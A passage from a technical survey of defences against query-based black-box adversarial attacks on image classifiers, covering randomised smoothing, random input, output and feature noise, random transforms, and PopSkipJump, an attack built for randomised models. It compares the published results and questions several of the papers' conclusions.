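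The attacks were HSJA, RayS and SurFree, a method the same three researchers had published in 2021. SurFree assumes that the boundary is smooth and uses its geometry to choose the next move, rather than estimating the boundary's direction by averaging. Each attack had up to 2,000 queries, and the score was the average ℓ2 distance between the original and the altered picture, so a larger distance means a better defence.

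Because the answers were random, an attack succeeded only if the system mislabelled the picture with probability at least P, set to either 50% or 80%. Measuring that probability takes repeated queries, so Maho and colleagues used a shortcut: a picture passed if at least a share P of its n copies got a wrong label in a single vote. At P = 80% this is stricter than the definition, because a ten-vote system returns a wrong majority 80% of the time when about 67% of copies are wrong on average. A picture can also pass by luck, since the test uses only one vote. This hardly affected the results, because an attack had to move a picture only slightly further to reach 80% than to reach 50%.

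By their count, the attackers needed distances at least 30 times the certified radius. The averages in their plots run up to roughly 50 for HSJA, 40 for SurFree and 17 for RayS, while the plotted certified radii stop at about 0.8. (For pictures with the very largest radii, the RayS factor looks closer to 15 or 20.)

All three attacks did worse when the vote was smaller. More noise lowered accuracy and added little protection. The retrained network at σ = 0.25 was no more robust than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, and against RayS it was less robust than an unsmoothed ResNet-50.

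### Why smaller votes got in the way

Binary search is the only tool that all three attacks share, and it works reliably only if every answer is correct. Suppose an attacker searches along a line from the original picture, at 0, to a misclassified one, at 10, and the boundary of g is at 5.2. The first query is at 5.0, where 45% of the noisy copies get the same wrong label. The correct answer is "right label", but a ten-vote system returns the wrong label 26% of the time, a 100-vote system about 13% of the time, and a 100,000-vote system almost never. After such an error, the search keeps the half from 0 to 5.0, which doesn't contain the boundary, so later queries can't find it. Maho and colleagues plotted where these searches ended, and the results clustered around the true boundary only for large n.

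HSJA performs worse under smoothing because its search can stop at a point off the boundary, where it then estimates the boundary's direction. Most probes from such a point return the same label, which biases the average. Sometimes every probe returned the same label, which gives no information about direction, and HSJA crashed. Smoothing has little effect on the estimate itself if the attacker's probing steps are larger than the smoothing noise. Under that condition, Maho and colleagues found that the directions estimated with and without smoothing agreed closely.

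SurFree does not compute an average that randomness could distort, but its geometry also assumes a starting point on a smooth boundary. RayS relies much less on the boundary search. A bad search gives it an inaccurate distance for one direction, but it can still flip the next block of signs. Maho and colleagues give this as the reason RayS was affected least.

A small vote gives only limited protection. Submitting a picture ten times to a ten-vote system reveals nearly as much as submitting it once to a 100-vote system, so an attacker who expects random answers can recover the lost precision with extra queries. None of the three attacks does this. PopSkipJump, an attack designed for random answers, had already appeared in 2021, and *Closing the Gap* (2023), a paper on defences against query-based attacks, chose it as "the only attack that considers a probabilistic classifier".

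### Why more noise added little

Part of the extra distance has nothing to do with random answers. Smoothing also moves the boundary itself, and the direction of the move depends on how the network's original boundary curves. Maho and colleagues use an approximation from reliability engineering. For a correctly labelled point at a distance of β standard deviations from the network's boundary, the probability that a noisy copy gets the wrong label is roughly

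Φ(−β) · ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ),

where the κᵢ are the boundary's curvatures in each direction along it. If the boundary is flat, every κᵢ is 0 and the probability reaches one half only at β = 0, so smoothing leaves the boundary where it was. If the wrong-label region bulges towards the picture, the curvatures are positive, fewer copies land in it, and the smoothed boundary lies further away. If the right-label region is the one that bulges, the smoothed boundary lies closer.

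Even slight curvature can matter, because the noise moves each copy so far. At σ = 0.05, the noise in an ImageNet picture has a length of about 19.4, nearly all of it perpendicular to any line the attacker follows. Suppose the wrong label applies only inside a ball of radius 49. At a point just inside the surface, almost every noisy copy lands outside the ball and gets the right label. The attacker has to go 4 units deeper before half of the copies stay inside. Maho and colleagues saw a shift of this size on a ResNet-50. They started from an adversarial picture on the unprotected network's boundary and continued in the same direction, and the smoothed label changed only after about another 4 units.

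Larger noise should strengthen this effect, but also the opposite effect wherever the right-label region bulges. It also makes the network misclassify more copies of ordinary pictures, so the right label starts with a smaller majority. Maho and colleagues don't separate these effects, so this is only a likely explanation of their result. Disrupting the binary search is no reason to raise σ either, since the vote on the boundary is already equally likely to go either way at σ = 0.05.

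### Good settings for one purpose are bad for the other

A vote of ten with σ = 0.05 worked best against these three attacks, but it is close to the worst choice available for a certificate. The next table gives the sampling cap on the certified radius for the noise levels in the experiment, at the same 0.1% failure probability as before.

| Votes | σ = 0.05 (about 3 points of accuracy lost) | σ = 0.15 (about 12 lost) | σ = 0.25, retrained (about 12 lost) |
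|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Ten unanimous votes certify almost no robustness, because a label with a true share of only 50.1% would still win all ten about one time in a thousand.

An operator could certify each picture with 100,000 votes and answer queries with ten. That would restore the certified radius for g, but users would still get the ten-vote system's answers, which can be wrong inside that radius, as described above. The low noise level is harder to overcome, because at σ = 0.05 even 100,000 votes can't certify a radius above 0.19.

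Certifying may take less computation in future. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the large vote, so one pass through that network replaces thousands of noisy evaluations. It then lowers the prediction by a margin set with conformal calibration, a statistical method that checks predictions against held-out examples. Guarantees of this kind generally hold on average over inputs that resemble those examples. Attackers deliberately choose unusual pictures, so a radius obtained this way is a weaker guarantee than one from a fresh vote on the picture itself.

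### How much of the gap comes from weak attacks

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the distance at which an attack succeeds is an upper bound. A factor of 30 between them could mean that the certified radius is far below the true distance, that the attacks only find examples much farther away than the nearest one, or both.

Cohen and colleagues had already run a white-box attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, the noise level of Maho and colleagues' noise-trained network. The attack found a wrong label within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified pictures, and within twice the radius for 53%. So for about half of the pictures, a hard-label attack that stops at 30 times the radius ends at least 15 times as far from the original picture as the nearest adversarial example.

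White-box attacks on smoothing were also improving. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an earlier method maximised the wrong quantity. Let F be the network's score for the right label on one noisy copy of a picture. The earlier method maximised the average of −log F, but an attack on the vote should maximise −log of the average F. Suppose one altered picture scores 0.9 on half of its copies and 0.0001 on the rest, and another scores 0.3 on every copy. The earlier method would choose the first picture because its very low scores dominate the average of −log F (4.66 against 1.20 for the second). But the second is the better attack on the smoothed scores, because its average score is lower (0.3 against 0.45).

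On CIFAR-10, the corrected attack brought the measured robustness of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers closer to their certificates. With one noise sample per step, it was weaker than an ordinary attack that ignored the smoothing, but it improved with more samples, up to about 128. Salman and colleagues then used it for training, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a distance of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0, sometimes with a small loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their classifiers' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers under attack.

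They also tried a gradient-free version, which averages the noise vectors weighted by the label each copy receives, much like HSJA's estimate. It works on hard labels, but they found it "quite weak", probably because the estimate varies too much from one sample to the next. It also uses the label of every copy, whereas a customer of the deployed system sees only the result of the vote. The attack is weak even with this extra information, so it is not surprising that HSJA stopped far from the nearest adversarial example.

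The query budget also explains some of the gap. Maho and colleagues judged that 1,000 queries already gave good results, and chose 2,000 so that the attacks would reach their full potential. But Chen and colleagues' tests showed that HSJA gets much closer to the original image with 20,000 queries. After 1,000, its median distance on undefended ImageNet networks was still more than ten times the largest radius in the table above.

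Since the attacker can choose the attack, the defence should be judged by its worst result, which here is against RayS. The defence made HSJA and SurFree produce conspicuously altered pictures, but the average RayS ℓ2 distance of 17 on an ImageNet picture is a change of about 0.044 per colour value, which is within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 at which researchers normally test RayS.

### Later tests

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come close to a follow-up in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, using a newer hard-label attack. Their attack models the noise explicitly and succeeded 87.2% of the time against a network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. They seem to have attacked the network alone, without the vote, and they don't relate the result to a certified radius, so it is evidence about noise training more than about smoothing.

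*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests the majority vote in a system that uses a language model to detect malicious network traffic. The system votes over 20 noisy copies of each input at σ = 0.25. The test uses a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares altered inputs on a different model and then submits them, so random answers can't mislead a search. The share of inputs that resisted the attack was still higher than the certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to certifying with only 200 samples, but a weak attack would produce the same pattern. The comparison is also loose because the attack's limit is an ℓ∞ distance, while the certificate covers the same number as an ℓ2 distance.

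Newer hard-label attacks depend on binary search to different degrees. ADBA, from Wang and colleagues, never locates the boundary exactly, so it avoids the step where smoothing did the most damage in 2022, although a random answer can still make it keep the worse of two directions. The attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still measures distances by binary search, but it takes part of its direction estimate from other networks the attacker holds. The defence can't randomise those networks' outputs, so that part of the estimate would stay intact however few votes the system takes.

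## Adding random noise to every query

A smoothed classifier has to label many noisy copies of a picture to give one answer. A much cheaper defence adds noise to the submitted picture once, labels that single copy and returns the result. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, call this Small Noise Defense, and Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, call it Random Noise Defense. The method is the same. For each query x, the system returns the label of

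x + νv, where v ~ N(0, I),

and it draws a new v every time, even if the same picture comes in twice. This takes one extra line of code, no retraining and almost no computing time.

The noise is much weaker than in randomised smoothing. At ν = 0.01, it typically moves a colour value by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels, compared with 64 for smoothing at σ = 0.25. Byun and colleagues found that noise of this size changed a CIFAR-10 network's label for only 2.1% of clean pictures, but for about 25% of queries during four hard-label attacks. The rate is higher during attacks because they spend most of their queries close to the decision boundary.

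### Why the ratio of the two noises matters

Suppose HSJA has reached a point on a flat boundary. Each probe moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by a random distance of typical size μ, and the defender's noise then moves it by another random distance of typical size ν. The attacker wants to know on which side of the boundary the probe alone would have landed. The returned label is misleading with probability

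(1/π) · arctan(ν/μ).

This is 3% if the defender's noise is a tenth of the attacker's, 25% if they are equal, and 47% if the defender's is ten times larger. It never reaches 50%, so the labels still hold some information, unlike those in the coin-toss strip of the first section, and HSJA's average still points in the right direction. But the attacker needs 1 + (ν/μ)² times as many probes for the same accuracy, which is twice as many when the two are equal and 101 times as many when the defender's noise is ten times larger.

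The attacker can respond with larger probing steps. These don't make HSJA's estimate less accurate on a flat boundary, but real boundaries curve, and the theorem's bound on the estimate's error grows with the square of the step. The defender can then raise ν, but this lowers clean accuracy.

### Bounds that point the wrong way for a defender

Qin and colleagues analyse this ratio for score-based attacks. Let f be the right class's score minus the highest other score, which the attacker tries to push below zero. A common attack estimates the slope of f from two queries, and under the defence the estimate becomes

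g = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u,

where u is the attacker's random direction and v₁ and v₂ are the defender's two noise draws. If f has limited steepness, the expected number of queries that the attack needs to converge is at most a constant times (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no defence, this bound is about 6 times higher at equal noise and about 230 times higher at a ratio of ten.

But this is an upper bound on the number of queries the attack needs to converge, and a defender needs a lower bound. A second theorem, for attacks that try random changes and keep those that lower f, has the same limitation. It shows that the noise reverses a comparison with probability *at most* 2Lν√d/|h|, where L is the steepness limit and h is the true change in f, but the actual probability could be much lower.

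The experiments support the idea that the ratio matters. The next table gives success rates for NES, a score-based attack that estimates slopes in this way, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The figures come from *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021).

| Attacker's μ | CIFAR-10, no defence | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 | ImageNet, no defence | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
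|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 38% | 31% | 86% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 56% | 52% | 88% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 95% | 82% | 69% |

An attacker who increases μ from 0.0001 to 0.01 removes nearly all of the protection on CIFAR-10 and most of it on ImageNet, without any extra queries. Qin and colleagues point out that earlier tests of small noise overlooked this and overestimated how much the noise protects. Increasing μ too far weakens the attack, and at μ = 0.05, NES fails on 23% of ImageNet pictures even without a defence.

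### Can averaging cancel the noise?

An attacker can also submit each picture M times and average the scores. With unlimited repeats, the averages are the exact values of a fixed, smooth function, so the attacker faces an ordinary noiseless problem. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging helps only a little, because they prove a bound for this attack with a term that stays above zero however large M becomes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because that term is there only because the bound is loose.

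Byun and colleagues object that this average differs from the original model's score. Their example is a function that returns the squared length of its input. For an all-zero ImageNet picture, the true value is 0, but at ν = 0.01 the average over noisy copies is 150,528 × 0.01², or about 15. This difference doesn't protect the system, because users receive the noisy model's answers and the attacker therefore needs to fool that model, not the original.

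The attacker's main obstacle is the number of queries. Averaging M answers reduces the noise only by a factor of √M, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 queries per point.

### Noise in the scores or inside the network

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, add the noise to the model's scores instead of the picture. For NES, they find that the signal-to-noise ratio of the slope estimate is at most 2L²β²/σ², where β is the attacker's probing step and σ is the defender's noise. This bound is proportional to the square of the same noise ratio as before.

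From this, Aithal and Li estimate that at σ = 0.01 the attack would need about 5,000 times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and 90 billion times as many on ImageNet. These figures come from a simplified model in which the noise only changes the length of each step along a path that already leads to the goal. They also depend on several constants that Aithal and Li chose by hand, so the figures are not lower bounds for attacks on real networks.

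If the system returns only labels, noise in the scores matters only when the top two scores are close. The noise swaps two scores separated by a gap of Δ with probability Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)). At σ = 0.01, this is 8% for a gap of 0.02 and 0.02% for a gap of 0.05. The defence thus randomises answers only in a thin band around the decision boundary, which some later defences do deliberately. Aithal and Li give only a verbal argument for extending their analysis to hard-label attacks, which is that noisy labels must also make the attacker's estimate noisy.

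Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the hidden features, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Their theorem covers score-based attacks that try random changes. The probability that the attacker draws the wrong conclusion from a comparison increases with

q = (2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕL‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖².

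Here ν and μ are variances, L is the attacker's objective, and the two gradients measure how strongly L changes with the hidden features h and the picture x. If L is linear near x, the probability is (1/π) · arctan(√q), which again levels off at one half.

Because of the second factor in q, the defender can choose which layer to add noise to, as well as how much to add. In some layers, noise disturbs the attacker more for the same loss of clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the second factor rose after one step towards an adversarial example, so the protection should get stronger as an attack proceeds.

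The analysis of hard-label attacks is an approximation without a theorem. Attacks such as RayS check whether a new direction reaches the decision boundary within r, the shortest distance found so far. If the true distance in the new direction is g, the answer depends on the sign of the sum of two terms, (r − g) times the local slope and noise with variance ν‖∇ₕL‖². The attacker can therefore still recognise a much better direction, but gets nearly random answers about a slightly better one.

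### What kind of guarantee each analysis gives

| Defence | Score-based attacks | Hard-label attacks | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Noise Defense | informal argument | informal argument | empirical defence |
| Random Noise Defense | three theorems | outside these theorems | attack-specific analysis |
| Output noise | theorems and an approximate query count | extension in words | attack-specific analysis |
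| Randomised features | one theorem | linear approximation | attack-specific analysis |

None of these results is a query-bound guarantee, because each assumes that the attacker follows a particular procedure.

Input noise provides a very small existence certificate, although neither paper on it claims one. By the smoothing theorem, if the system labels a picture correctly with probability p, it labels every picture within an ℓ2 distance of νΦ⁻¹(p) from it correctly at least half the time. With ν = 0.01 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.023. Byun and colleagues allowed their attackers an ℓ2 distance of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, so the certificate does not cover the pictures those attacks produce.

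### Results against hard-label attacks

Byun and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on a ResNet-20, with 10,000 queries per picture, and 250 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-50, with 20,000 per picture. Besides HSJA and the Boundary Attack, they used Sign-OPT, which estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, and GeoDA, which treats the boundary near a picture as flat. The table shows clean accuracy and each attack's success rate, in per cent.

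| Dataset and noise | Clean accuracy | Boundary Attack | Sign-OPT | HSJA | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.3 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 91.3 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 81.9 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 90.6 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet, none | 76.1 | not tested | 88.0 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 76.1 | not tested | 8.0 | 32.4 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, 0.01 | 75.5 | not tested | 7.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

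At a noise level of 0.01, clean accuracy falls by less than one percentage point on both datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy under HSJA rises from almost zero to about 69%, and Sign-OPT fails completely, ending at an average distance of 88 compared with 2.4 without the defence. No certified defence comes close to this combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but these attacks treat every answer as correct.

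Increasing the noise to 0.02 reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 87.6% and raised HSJA's success rate from 22.7% to 30.1%. The larger noise probably produced more wrong labels by chance, so more attacks appeared successful.

The adaptive test used a version of HSJA that submits each picture several times and takes the most common label. The next table compares it with ordinary HSJA on CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 0.01 and with the same total number of queries for both attacks.

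| Total queries | HSJA without repeats | HSJA with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 per picture) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 per picture) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 per picture) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 per picture) |

Byun and colleagues' figures show that repeating queries helps the attacker at budgets of 100,000 and 200,000 queries but not at 10,000, so their conclusion that repeats don't help at a given budget is too general. Ordinary HSJA hardly benefits from a larger budget, while the version with repeats is still improving at 200,000 queries, the largest budget tested. Even with that budget, 20 times the 10,000-query one, the attack succeeds half as often as it does against an undefended model.

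Repeating each query ten times also raised the Boundary Attack's success rate from 20.0% to 32.9%, but made no real difference to Sign-OPT or GeoDA. All of these attacks use the same number of repeats even far from the boundary, where one answer would be enough. PopSkipJump was built for random answers, so it is a harder test of the defence.

The results for output noise depend even more on the attack. Aithal and Li report that on CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.01 cut the success rate of untargeted Sign-OPT from 100% to 0%, and that of its predecessor, OPT, from 100% to 17%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 88% of pictures, using about a million queries for each. Unlike the other two, it doesn't estimate a slope that the noise could spoil. Cutting its success rate to 9% took noise with σ = 0.1, well above 0.02, the highest level at which Aithal and Li found almost no loss of clean accuracy.

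In targeted attacks on ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.01 cut the success rate of a label-only version of NES from 90% to 21%, of OPT from 100% to 20% and of Sign-OPT from 100% to 0%. All the ImageNet figures for OPT and Sign-OPT are multiples of 10%, which suggests they come from very few images.

Nguyen and colleagues compared input noise with randomised features on CIFAR-10, using SignFlip, a hard-label attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel changes. For a VGG19 network, accuracy under attack rose from 6.4% to 86.0% with input noise and to 76.5% with randomised features, while clean accuracy fell by just under 3 points with either. On a ResNet-50, input noise again gave higher accuracy under attack (85.5% against 82.5%) and lost less clean accuracy. The advantage the theorem predicts for randomised features therefore didn't appear against this attack. The comparison didn't include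 a hard-label attack that repeats its queries.

A defence that works well against score-based attacks may not help against hard-label attacks. Another defence in the same comparison alters the scores to mislead the attacker but keeps the label the same. It is effective against score-based attacks, but accuracy under SignFlip, a hard-label attack, was 5.7% with the defence and 6.4% without it.

### Results against score-based attacks

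The attacks in Qin and colleagues' main comparison were better tuned than those in most of the hard-label tests. For each attack, they chose the best probing step and the best number of repeats from 1, 5 and 10. The attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandit is another attack that estimates slopes, and Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

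| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES success | Bandit success | Square success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Noise 0.02 | 93.6 | 95 | 52 | 88 |
| Noise 0.05, fine-tuned | 92.4 | 48 | 16 | 62 |
| Noise 0.05, adversarially trained | 87.4 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| ImageNet, none | 74.9 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Noise 0.02 | 73.0 | 76 | 46 | 90 |
| Noise 0.05, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 58 | 40 | 85 |
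| Noise 0.05, adversarially trained | 58.2 | 14 | 19 | 61 |

Fine-tuning means training the finished network a little longer on noisy pictures, for 50 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. It lets the defender raise the noise from 0.02 to 0.05 and lose only one or two more points of accuracy, but it doesn't restore the original accuracy. The total loss is then about 4 points on each dataset, and the share of mislabelled pictures on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.4% to 7.6%. The Square attack still succeeds on most pictures.

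Adversarial training protects much more than noise does but reduces accuracy far more. With adversarial training alone, the Square attack's success rate was 50% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on ImageNet, and clean accuracy was 89.5% and 61.6% respectively. Adding noise to those networks lowered the success rate by about 23 points on each dataset.

Averaging the answers to repeated queries helped some attacks even within a fixed budget of 10,000 queries. At a noise level of 0.02, repeating each query ten times cut Square's failure rate from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. NES gained little on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse on ImageNet, where the repeats left it too few steps.

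Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect. They adjusted each defence to lower a VGG19 network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.4 points. After 10,000 queries of the ordinary Square attack, the network labelled 58.4% of pictures correctly with randomised features and 27.1% with input noise. When Square used the same 10,000 queries to average ten answers at a time, the figures dropped to 23.1% and 3.2%.

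Robustness also depends on the network. On ImageNet, at a loss of about 2 points of clean accuracy, randomised features kept accuracy under the ordinary Square attack at 22.2% for VGG19, 41.5% for a ResNet-50 and 69.0% for DeiT, a newer transformer network. The corresponding figures for input noise were 17.8%, 39.8% and 66.0%.

Aithal and Li tested whether an attacker could overcome output noise by repeating each query up to 1,000 times and averaging the scores. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.01, this raised the success rate of AutoZOOM, a targeted score-based attack, only from 20% to 30%. However, the defence corrected the noisy scores whenever they would have changed the top label. This preserved clean accuracy, but it also means the defence would have no effect in a system that returns only labels.

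Noise also gives less protection when the attacker has another source of information. The Subspace Attack, which uses other networks to choose its directions, succeeded on 61% of ImageNet pictures with 20,000 queries against Small Noise Defense at a noise level of 0.01, compared with 8% for HSJA.

### Random cropping and rotation

*Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noise with a random crop, enlarged back to full size, or a random rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction. Training often includes such changes, so networks should tolerate them better than noise. The paper applies them to adversarially trained networks and reports results for a single pass and for a vote over 10 or 50 altered copies, which takes more computation.

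The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The Square attack averaged 50 answers at each step and used up to 500,000 queries per picture, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. For the noise defence, the system adds up the scores from the copies instead of counting votes.

| Added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy, 50 copies | Accuracy under attack, 50 copies | Clean accuracy, one copy | Accuracy under attack, one copy |
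|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7 | 36.1 | 82.7 | 36.1 |
| Random noise | 80.9 | 46.1 | 81.5 | 37.4 |
| Random crop | 81.6 | 48.4 | 80.2 | 26.4 |
| Random rotation | 82.2 | 49.8 | 79.4 | 39.0 |

With one copy per answer, noise and rotation add only 1 to 3 points, and random cropping is worse than no random change. This is probably partly because the test checks for a wrong label at every step of the attack, so one unlucky crop among thousands is enough for the attack to count as a success. A vote across several copies removes most of these errors. On ImageNet, one copy kept more of the benefit. In a test on 200 pictures, accuracy under attack rose from 10.5% to 24.0% with cropping and 26.0% with rotation, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5% and 69.5%.

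The protection comes from the randomness. When Ali and colleagues rotated every picture by the same 10 degrees, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 26.6%, below the undefended network's 36.1%.

They also conclude that noise is much more vulnerable than rotation to an attacker who averages 50 answers instead of 10. The evidence for this is weak, because they ran the 10-answer and 50-answer tests on different networks. Rotation's lead over noise was 0.9 points on a ResNet-50 with 10 answers, and 3.7 and 4.6 points on two other networks with 50.

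All of these results are for score-based attacks. Ali and colleagues chose Square because they found it stronger than hard-label attacks against randomised inputs. But Nguyen and colleagues had found that RayS, a hard-label attack, beat the score-based attacks in their tests, so the figures for cropping and rotation may not carry over to a hard-label attacker.

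## Attacks designed for models that answer at random

Most of the attacks described so far treat every label as correct, so a few random answers can mislead them. An attacker who expects random answers can estimate how often they are wrong and collect enough answers to compensate. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) rebuilt HSJA in this way in *PopSkipJump*. They knew of no earlier hard-label attack that did so, although white-box attackers had already got past several randomised defences by adapting to the noise.

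These attacks are designed for a system in which each picture has a fixed probability of receiving each label, and every submission is an independent draw. Such a system could be a deliberately randomised defence, a service that passes its queries to several different networks, or a panel of people whose answers vary.

### Why one wrong answer does so much damage

At a flip rate of 5%, a 26-query binary search on an ImageNet picture has a 74% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. An early error ruins both the search and the direction estimate that follows, as it did in the attacks on smoothed classifiers. A late error has little effect because the search has already narrowed the line to a tiny interval.

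Random labels can also disrupt HSJA's last step, which halves the step size until the model mislabels the new point. A random wrong label can end the halving at a point that is still on the correct side of the boundary. The next binary search then runs between two pictures that the model labels correctly, probably with no boundary between them.

### A binary search that allows for errors

PopSkipJump replaces the exact search with one that keeps track of probabilities. Let x be the position on the line from the misclassified picture, at 0, to the original, at 1. The attack assumes that the probability of getting the right label at x is

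p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · S(s(x − z)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)).

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The unknowns are the boundary's position z, the steepness s of the change there, and the flip rate ε. Well inside the wrong region, the right label still appears with probability ε, and near the original it appears with probability 1 − ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the true probabilities along many search lines and found roughly this shape for almost every picture they checked.

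The attack starts with a grid of possible values for z, s and ε, all equally likely. It queries the point expected to give the most information about them, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats.

For example, suppose the misclassified picture is at 0, the original is at 4, and the attacker knows that the flip rate is 10%. The boundary is initially equally likely to lie in any of the four unit intervals. A query at 2 returns the right label, which suggests that the boundary is below 2. An exact search would now discard everything above 2, but the noisy search gives the four intervals probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. A query at 1 returns a wrong label, which raises the interval from 1 to 2 to 75% and leaves about 8% for each of the others. If a second query at 2 then returns a wrong label, contradicting the first, the probabilities become 4%, 32%, 32% and 32%. The boundary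 may well be above 2 after all, and a few more queries will settle which interval contains it.

The search only needs to find the boundary accurately enough for the direction estimate. Every ten queries or so, the attack calculates how many probes the estimate would need from the current best guess. It stops searching when ten more queries would save no more than ten probes.

### How many probes the direction estimate needs

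HSJA's estimate averages random directions, reversing those that lead back to the right label. Each random direction has one component that points across the boundary and d − 1 components that run along it. Scale the directions so that each component has a typical size of 1, and let α be the average of the component across the boundary after the reversals. The components along the boundary cancel only partly, and after n probes they leave a sideways error with a squared length of about (d − 1)/n. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is therefore about

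C = α / √(α² + (d − 1)/n),

and solving for n gives

n ≈ C²(d − 1) / (α²(1 − C²)).

For a sharp, flat boundary with the probes centred on it, α = (1 − 2ε)√(2/π), which is about 0.8 without flips. The factor 1 − 2ε appears because a flip reverses a probe's contribution, so each flip loses one correct answer and cancels another.

PopSkipJump first calculates the C that HSJA would reach with its usual number of probes if every answer were correct. It then puts the estimated noise into the formula to find how many probes give the same C. An MNIST picture has 784 values, so 100 noiseless probes give a C of 0.27, which means the estimated direction is 74 degrees away from the true one. HSJA can use such rough estimates because it makes a new one each round. At a flip rate of 10%, reaching the same C takes 156 probes.

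α also shrinks when the label probabilities change gradually across the boundary, as they do under input noise, and larger probes again help. HSJA's probes have a length of 1/d times the current distance from the original, or 0.13% of it on MNIST and 0.03% on CIFAR-10. PopSkipJump raises this to 28% and 18.5%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked on networks without noise that HSJA's results barely changed with probes of this size. Against uniform flips, larger probes gain nothing, because the answers are equally unreliable everywhere.

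### What a uniform flip rate costs each side

The table below uses Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula to calculate how much accuracy the defender loses by forcing the attacker to make extra queries, which they don't work out themselves. The figures are not test results. They assume a model with 92% clean accuracy and a defence that flips every answer with the same probability. In the ten-class case, a flip picks one of the other nine labels at random, and the attacker will accept any wrong label.

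| Flip rate | Two classes: clean accuracy | Two classes: queries multiplied by | Ten classes: clean accuracy | Ten classes: queries multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 1 | 92.0% | 1 |
| 5% | 87.8% | 1.2 | 87.4% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 83.6% | 1.6 | 82.9% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 75.2% | 2.8 | 73.8% | 1.7 |
| 40% | 58.4% | 25 | 55.6% | 3.2 |
| 45% | 54.2% | 100 | 51.0% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 50.0% | no limit | 46.4% | 5.1 |

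With two classes, the number of probes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². Clean accuracy is 0.92(1 − ε) + 0.08ε, so the model's lead over a coin toss, initially 42 percentage points, is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The number of probes is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the remaining lead, and the defender has to give up most of that lead to slow the attack substantially. Making the attack need 100 times as many probes removes nine tenths of the lead and leaves a model that is right 54% of the time.

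Random label flips give less protection when there are more classes. With ten classes, eight out of nine flips on the wrong side of the boundary replace one wrong label with another, which doesn't mislead an attacker who only wants to know whether the label is wrong. The multiplier falls to 1/(1 − 10ε/9)², and the labels become uninformative only at a flip rate of 90%.

These multipliers apply to PopSkipJump's direction estimate, which takes at least 100 times as many queries as its noisy search. They are specific to this method, and a different attack might need fewer extra queries.

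### Repeating a query

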